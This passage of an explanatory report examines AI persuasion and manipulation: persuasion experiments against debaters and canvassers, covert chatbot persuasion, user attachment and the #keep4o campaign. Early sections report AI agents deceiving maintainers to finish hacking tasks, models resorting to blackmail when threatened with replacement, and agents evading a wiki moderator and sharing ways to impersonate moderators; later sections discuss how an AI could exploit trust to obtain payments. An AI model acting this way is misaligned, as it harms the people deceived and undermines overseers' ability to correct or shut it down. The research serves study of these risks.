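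A model that suspects its surroundings are artificial may behave better or worse than usual. If it suspects that researchers are judging its conduct, it may behave better, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail simulation. If it merely thinks that the other people are simulated, it may behave worse, because deceiving them seems to hurt nobody. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. But it misjudged some of the evidence, for instance by miscounting a 64-character code as 63 characters and calling it fake. Since Mythos 5 made the same kind of claim about a real person, developers can't rely on such a model to deceive only simulated people.

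### Shortcuts or independent aims?

In a separate case, OpenAI's agents turned a neglected German programming wiki into a message board in May and June 2026. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When a human moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents noticed and made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Some posts shared possible ways to impersonate the site's moderators, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents had evidently thought of impersonation, though sharing a method is weaker evidence of manipulation than using it.

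Thousands of agents secretly helped each other and evaded a moderator, but their messages suggest a more ordinary motive than a common cause. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents seem to have had a time limit on their research tasks and to have left each other answers so that they could finish in time.

In the other cases without a staged threat, the models were taking shortcuts to an assigned goal, like the agent in the licence case. GPT-4 lied to get past a CAPTCHA, and Mythos 5 and Astra deceived maintainers, real or simulated, to solve a hacking exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's bias was probably towards completing its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

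The blackmail simulations come closer to the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Anthropic had given the models a goal, so they might have resisted shutdown to keep pursuing it. But some still resorted to blackmail when the simulated company's plans no longer conflicted with that goal and the only threat was replacement. However, the researchers had written the threat, the secret and the deadline into the scenario. A model that resorts to blackmail when threatened would not necessarily try to make itself harder to replace when it is not.

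Evidence of a lasting drive for power would be, for example, an agent keeping money or accounts after its task was over, or pursuing the same unassigned aim through several unrelated jobs. In the closest published case, one agent left accounts for others in July, but the agents that used them were working on the same challenge.

Agents that manipulate people only as a shortcut can still do a great deal of damage, since all this requires is a difficult task and a person in the way. These hacking exercises are poorly suited to showing whether an agent would manipulate people for any other purpose. In the institute's simulated exercises, the run ends when the agent submits the right answer, so a successful agent has no time left to use its false identities for anything else.

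## How persuasive are AI systems compared with skilled people?

A student had warned the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code in July 2026, so his refusal is poor evidence of how persuasive AI systems usually are. To measure persuasiveness, researchers ask people what they think about an issue, have an AI or another person try to change their minds, and then ask again. In early experiments, AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people. By 2026 they were more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in short text conversations with strangers.

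### The early results

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, all available by May 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, AI was ahead of people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from no difference at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and it allows comparisons between studies that used different scales.)

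The results varied widely between studies. The earliest tended to find AI somewhat less persuasive than people, and adding newer studies moved the average towards a tie. Better models could explain this, but the task had changed too. In the GPT-3 studies, participants read a single message, while in most later ones they could hold a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues controlled for model, topic and format together, AI did much better in conversations. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which suggests that twelve results were too few to separate the effects of these three factors.

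One of the seven studies was an early version of Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and their human partners earned money for getting them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Other quiz takers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their partner. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude, compared with 59.9% with a human.

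Claude's lead was larger when it was trying to mislead. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. That rose to about 38% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and 45% when Claude did. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, was also better than human partners at misleading quiz takers, but it did not do significantly better overall.

### Tournament winners, canvassers and debaters

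The human partners in the quiz had a financial incentive but no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had both. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, publishing their plans before collecting data, and recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were chatting with. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group. The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed the models to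 persuade mainly by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and held practice conversations. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of these groups won up to £1,000.

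| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Skill clearly helped, since the debaters changed opinions nearly twice as much as the random workers did. But AI had a larger effect than either group, about 13 percentage points. Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 275 people did better than the AI average, and the most persuasive person was 4 points behind it. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

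Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by only about 1 point, which could have been chance. AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because this analysis estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment.)

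### Why did AI win?

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Longer messages have room for more factual claims, whether or not they are true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down one made about 12. Across the groups of people and versions of AI, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in how much each changed opinions. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

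The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. So an AI that made things up in a conversation like this would apparently lose little persuasiveness or trust, at least until somebody checked its claims.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. The link between claims and persuasion comes from comparing 13 group averages, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a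 sign of a strong case.

Earlier work is consistent with this. The AI Security Institute helped to run three experiments that tested 19 models on over 700 political issues with more than 76,000 participants. How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it tailored its messages to the individual. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, part of Claude's advantage seemed to come from words of total certainty, such as "completely". Hackenburg's team looked for the same pattern in the policy conversations and didn't find it, so what works may depend on the task.

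If speed and volume are AI's main advantage, its lead over a working fraudster may be smaller than its lead over a debater. The experimenters stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, to prevent the use of AI-written messages, but a fraudster can do both. The workers in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied used scripts and ChatGPT, and a person can paste a page of prepared text and send it almost as quickly as an AI can.

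### Signatures and donations

An AI that needs money or access has to get people to act, so changing their opinions about government policy is of little use to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the 14,779 British adults in the study could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address.

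In the first of two experiments, talking to an AI about the petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points, compared with talking to an AI about something neutral. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points. The larger figure has had more attention. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reviewed two years of the institute's research, with more than 80,000 participants in all. Citing that review, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of people signing rose from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment.

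The second experiment tested new strategies for getting people to act, but these can't account for the whole difference. Both experiments included an instruction to persuade by giving information about the issue, and it raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. Something about the participants, the models or the set-up must also have changed. A range of 13 to 20 points is a fairer summary than either number alone.

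Hackenburg and colleagues found that the versions of AI that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The two effects had no significant correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, or across eight strategies in the second. They could easily have missed a weak correlation, because the strategies differed so little in how many people they got to sign. But the second experiment showed one clear contrast: giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. A strategy that combined all the others got the most signatures, raising the signing rate by 23.7 points.

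Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. So the AI was mostly getting sympathetic people to sign something they hadn't yet signed. The Unification Church's recruiters also depended on finding people who were already open to their message. An AI that needs help may find it easier to get someone who half agrees to act than to win over an opponent.

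The donation experiment, the fourth in the comparison with experts, compared the AI with human persuaders, which the petition experiments did not do. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and had them compete with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Each participant asked to donate received a £1 bonus for taking part and could give away as much of it as they liked.

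The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus came partly from persuading more people to give, but more from persuading those who gave to give more. The petition experiments suggest that the effect varies a good deal. In the first, AI raised donations to the groups behind the petitions by only 4.9 percentage points of the bonus.

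It isn't clear why the AI did so well with donations. The explanation that it persuades through the volume of its claims comes from the experiments on opinions, and the researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI as a fundraiser. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive methods they were asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan what to do. But people who have just been persuaded may give high marks for everything, so these ratings are weak evidence about the cause.

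Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that people may behave differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. This objection is serious because AppcoUK had raised an average of about £36.50 per donor in its real campaigns for Save the Children. People giving up part of a £1 bonus didn't have to find a bank card or wonder whether they could afford it, and a skilled fundraiser might make a difference at those points.

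### How long do the effects last?

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all their participants to answer the questions again. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

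A small effect remained ten months later, so at least some of the original change was probably real. People who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep it up that long. AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which counts against the idea that it outperforms them by rushing people into opinions they drop as soon as they have time to think.

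Some AI conversations have had longer-lasting effects. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. However, that follow-up came much sooner, and the AI was arguing against a false belief, which may be easier to change lastingly than a view on policy.

The decay matters less if the AI needs someone to act immediately. A person who sends a payment or reveals a password has already done the damage, even if they regret it the next day. An AI seeking political protection needs supporters who still care when a vote or a shutdown decision comes up, and if it relied on a single conversation, it would have lost most of its influence by then. It could talk to the same people again, but these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

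### Is this superhuman persuasion?

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He didn't specify there what kind of persuasion he meant. The prediction has come true for changing a stranger's opinion on a policy issue in a quarter of an hour of typed conversation, at least against the experts tested so far. The researchers finished their experiments in May 2026, so they didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may be even more persuasive.

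Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, shaping what whole groups believe and inventing ideologies. By that definition, Linch places current AI between the typical person and the typical professional, mainly because its effects outside experiments look small. Linch accepts the experimental results, so the disagreement is about how much of persuasion a text conversation with a stranger can represent.

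Experiments can also underestimate AI, because research ethics rules limit the tactics it may use. Researchers from Zurich broke those rules by secretly running AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts invented personal histories, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. According to Linch, they changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, which had paid raters judge written arguments on similar topics, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so lying doesn't necessarily explain the gap. But a misaligned AI would not have to follow research ethics rules, and in that respect the Reddit experiment is closer to how such an AI might act.

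None of these experiments asked people to risk more than a small bonus or their name on a petition. A clerk who approves a suspicious payment could lose her job, and her company may have told her to phone before changing any account details. We can't assume the results would hold at higher stakes, because people usually think harder as the sums grow. Ethics rules make it hard to test persuasion when people could lose a great deal, so there may never be a good experiment on it.

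The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective. An AI might do worse than a colleague the clerk has known for years. It might also benefit from that relationship by pretending to be the colleague, as criminals do in invoice scams, or it could build a relationship of its own. The small experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which an AI chatted with volunteers for a week before asking a favour, is closer to this last case than the larger studies are.

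Finally, the participants had little reason to be on their guard. They had volunteered, the researchers were paying them, and most lost nothing by changing their minds. In earlier research, labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, but knowing that an AI wrote a message is different from suspecting that the message is meant to get something from you.

The quiz experiment comes closest to testing suspicion, because the partner sometimes worked against the quiz taker's interests. The experimenters warned everyone that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but Claude still misled more people than the human partners did. Its lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Liu and colleagues also tracked quiz takers who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong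 one. Afterward, these people chose Claude's answer 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had the same experience with a human partner chose that partner's answer 59.1% of the time, about as often as before, so Claude lost nearly all of its advantage after failing to mislead someone.

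## Why has AI persuasion had so little visible effect outside experiments?

When AI systems out-argued champion debaters, the researchers paid the participants to sit through a conversation about the issue. Outside experiments, people can ignore a message or change the subject, and most of what they ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics. In the summer of 2026, three researchers measured how much difference this makes by trying covert and open persuasion on the same pool of people.

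### Eight weeks of covert argument

The company behind a popular chatbot could try to steer what its users believe. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa while answering questions about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach by building their own chatbot service, with web search and voice chat. They emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who joined spent at least four weeks using the service for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

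The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week they held at least ten conversations. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could raise the subject only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for example when the user was talking about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their opinion, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

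| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to a basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical length of the passages about a basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

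The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight covert weeks. The covert effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction, and the 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues also chose a topic on which they expected persuasion to be easy, because few Americans have firm views about a basic income and politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas. They would expect even less movement on a more divisive issue.

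Volunteers were randomly assigned to the two conditions, and they were barely persuaded in one but persuaded a good deal in the other. The gap therefore can't be due to experiments attracting unusually persuadable people.

### Why was the covert effect so small?

The chatbot seldom had a chance to argue about a basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a basic income mentioned. The chatbot brought it up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and some of those mentions were too hedged to count as an argument for either side.

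But missed opportunities explain only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument moved people who did get it by 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing it more often didn't seem to help either. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but changed their minds no more. A couple of sentences in the middle of a chat about something else may be too little to persuade anyone.

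Timing also favoured the open conversation. The researchers asked for people's opinions immediately after it, whereas people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks before. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. This is only weak evidence, because whether people were in that group depended on the topics they chose. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the experiments with debaters, most of the effect had gone within five to ten months.

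Hiding the aim was probably not the main obstacle. In an earlier pilot on the same service, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to stress the benefits of social media for mental health, and paid users to discuss social media with it. These users moved 0.17 standard deviations further towards the chatbot's position than users who had a balanced chatbot. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to almost nothing by the end of September. The pilot's instruction was also more forceful, telling the chatbot to use the strongest arguments and leave out the harms. So covert persuasion can work reasonably well when somebody else supplies the topic and the chatbot is free to argue at length.

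A company could have its chatbot raise politics more often, but its users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would hurt its business by pushing harder. The evidence for this is thin. People in the covert group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But they were paid weekly, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers wouldn't have.

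A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could train a model specifically to persuade, which made models more persuasive in earlier experiments. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Most never switched from the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, to Claude Sonnet 5, which had done better when the researchers tested both in open conversations about a basic income.

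### What does attention cost?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that making AI persuasive is easier than getting somebody's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost a campaign between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though AI can write messages for almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI reduces much less.

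A campaign that waited for users to bring up politics with a chatbot would persuade few people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in late September 2026, when the midterm campaign was well under way. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for advice on how to vote. The people who do raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

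Some campaigns have tried using chatbots to start text conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, more than any team of volunteers could. Some people in the texting business told NPR that AI would revolutionise campaigning, while others thought political texts were annoying whoever wrote them (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026).

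In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10–20% of those who replied kept going for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce about 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 conversations of that length. Those conversations would be several times longer than the ones in the experiments with debaters, but anybody willing to text a campaign for an hour may well have supported the candidate already.

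### Can an election show that AI persuasion failed?

Tadepalli uses the texting result as part of a wider argument. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that outperforms expert persuaders in experiments. He reasons that if this skill carried over to the real world, we should see its effects, and he finds almost none.

His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. He writes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost badly. He adds that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If AI ads had been winning voters over late in the campaign, he would have expected the Republicans to do better than their polls.

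*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes its spending figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. It also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, though not necessarily 90% of the money. The $187 million was small compared with total ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). AI-generated ads therefore accounted for less than 3% of the total, if the two counts cover the same kinds of advertising.

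A more serious problem is that these ads were videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections as the AI in the experiments could. Simon notes that in experiments, a conversation with an AI changed opinions 41–52% more than a single written message did. Campaign ads have small effects whoever makes them, so a poor result for AI-generated ads is weak evidence about the effects of AI conversation.

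The parties also differed in much more than their use of AI. Democrats avoided AI ads and presented Republicans' use of them as a sign that the party couldn't be trusted, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). The ads might have won some voters and put off others, or had no effect while voters reacted to the economy or the president. Democrat James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the election's most deepfaked candidates, but we can't know whether he would have won by more without the deepfakes.

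Polls don't solve this problem. They can miss by four points because of who answers them or who turns out to vote, and they already include any voters the ads won over before the poll was taken. To isolate the effect, someone would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't receive the AI messages, as Selb and Munzert did when they compared places near and far from Hitler's speeches.

The texting figures show how easily a real effect could go unnoticed in an election. If 1.7% of people replied to a chatbot and it changed the votes of one in ten of them, which would be an impressive success rate, it would change 0.17% of the votes it targeted. That could decide a very close race, but nobody could detect it in a result where the polls were off by four points.

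So the midterms are good evidence against AI ads being able to swing an electorate by ten points or so, since an even larger effect would have had to cancel out the swing. They can't rule out the small effects we would expect given the attention bottleneck. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

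### Influence operations without an audience

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than campaigns do, so Tadepalli also looks at their record. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in countries such as Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda. In the first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli says none scored above 2, meaning they found no real audience. Many of these operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

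This fits the idea that attention is the scarce resource. An operation that has to answer its own posts has not attracted an audience to persuade. But the first report describes models that are now more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is his own experience of seeing hundreds of fake accounts argue online for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but fake accounts can also make an opinion look popular, as fake insiders do in an investment scam, and that apparent popularity might influence a reader who finds no single post convincing.

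### How good does that make AI at persuasion?

In October 2026, Linch estimated that AI's persuasive ability falls between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. The scale's two higher levels are the best humans (Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, for example) and anything clearly beyond them. The experiments alone would put AI at or above the typical professional, but Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of the real-world record, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate.

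Linch's guess seems plausible as an estimate of persuasion in Linch's broad sense, which includes capturing attention. Human professionals need this skill too. Salespeople, for example, have to get people to listen as well as convince them. But the guess rests on an impression that no one has tested by measurement. And if AI's main obstacle is getting attention, the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence about how well it argues once somebody is listening.

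The estimate may also be too low, because practical limits and ethics rules keep researchers from finding out everything a model can do. Linch (2026), who offers the estimate, still argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The most striking result from outside the laboratory came from the University of Zurich's secret experiment on ChangeMyView, where AI accounts with false identities were reportedly more persuasive than 98% of users. One account posed as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, which gave its opinion more authority than an anonymous stranger's would have had. Linch found the model's readiness to lie more informative than the 98% figure.

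The experiment was unethical because the forum's users hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't know they were confiding in software. People who had been through abuse may have discussed it with an AI that pretended to have been through it too. Reddit threatened legal action when the experiment became public in April 2025, and the university said the researchers would not publish their findings.

This also makes the result hard to rely on. Nobody outside the team can check the analysis properly, and the preliminary summary is no longer online. ChangeMyView users mark comments that changed their view with a symbol called a delta, but a delta might reflect a real change of mind, a small concession or politeness, and it doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. The forum's ordinary users are also a weak baseline, since many of them write quick comments without trying especially hard to persuade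 anyone.

Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with the explanation based on attention. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI accounts started with the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The experiment suggests that an AI could avoid much of that difficulty by going where people are already looking for arguments, advice or company.

### When a few people are enough

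Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, where a persuader needs a large audience. An AI that wanted money or access might need to persuade only one person. The phishing experiments suggest that a fraudster can succeed with a reply rate that would be too low for an election campaign.

Attention is also much easier to get from people whose job requires it. The clerk who approves licence payments has to read messages about them, and the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had to look at the code people sent him. Neither could ignore strangers as easily as a voter can ignore a text. An AI agent that already works for a company also has a relevant reason to make its requests. The covert chatbot had to wait for an excuse to mention a basic income, but an agent handling a licence renewal can bring up the payment in its first sentence.

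The clerk probably has no firm opinion about the renewal either, so the agent only has to make a false request look routine, as Rimasauskas did with Google and Facebook. This kind of success would show up in the company's accounts, if anyone noticed it at all, rather than in polls or on social media.

Still, an AI targeting one person has less room for failure than a campaign targeting a million. A campaign loses almost nothing when a voter deletes its message, but an AI that makes a clerk suspicious may have no one else who can release the payment.

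## Can attachment to an AI turn its users into its advocates?

An AI that needs one particular clerk's approval must avoid making her suspicious, which would be easier if she already trusted it. Suppose she had spent the winter telling a chatbot about her mother's illness, and it had always answered kindly. She might follow its advice without checking it. If the developer then announced it was withdrawing the chatbot, she might sign a petition to save it, even if the chatbot had never asked her to.

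Influence through attachment builds up over weeks. It can draw on what a person has confided, and it doesn't depend on any single message being convincing. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen treats relationships as a form of influence alongside persuasion and deception. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt closer to a chatbot donated more to its charity, about €1 more for each extra point of closeness they reported. This correlation is some evidence that closeness affects giving, but generous people may simply be quicker to feel close to a fundraiser.

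### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how attachment to an AI develops. The AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the study, in which 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by adding different amounts of a fixed adjustment to its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and behaved as if it wanted to get closer to the user. The coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

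People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank from 11 points out of 100 after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. Each week, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This measure of attachment rose over the same period, more steeply with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that they were about to lose the chatbot. A month of conversations with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve their wellbeing.

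A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from unadjusted Llama to the level that produced the most attachment.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, but 44% did it, compared with about 28% of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who said goodbye after the month had also reported much more sadness about parting. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to talk daily or only once, and some goodbyes were probably just politeness. Overall, people with warm versions of the chatbot were no more likely to say goodbye than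 people with cold ones, since the coldest version also received a fair number of goodbyes.

One result suggests that an AI doesn't need to know much about someone to win their attachment. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but its memory had little effect on how attached they became. They still found warm versions without any memory more personal than cold ones. Participants were generally comfortable confiding in the chatbot, and an AI could use what people confide for other purposes, such as choosing the right moment to ask for a favour.

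After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were also about 5 points out of 100 more inclined than the others to think that AI systems really are conscious, though most still doubted it. A single conversation had no such effect. Anyone who believes that an AI can suffer has a moral reason to object when its developer switches it off.

None of this shows that attached users will do what an AI asks. The researchers did test whether the chatbots could change participants' moral views and get them to donate part of a £5 bonus, but they are reporting those results separately.

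### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The best real example of users defending an AI is the #keep4o protest, which began when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision in less than 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users got GPT-4o back.

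That was the campaign's only clear victory. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving emotional conversations to other models even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this, called it a safety measure and kept doing it. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its newer models and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Campaigners replied that this figure was misleading because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned.

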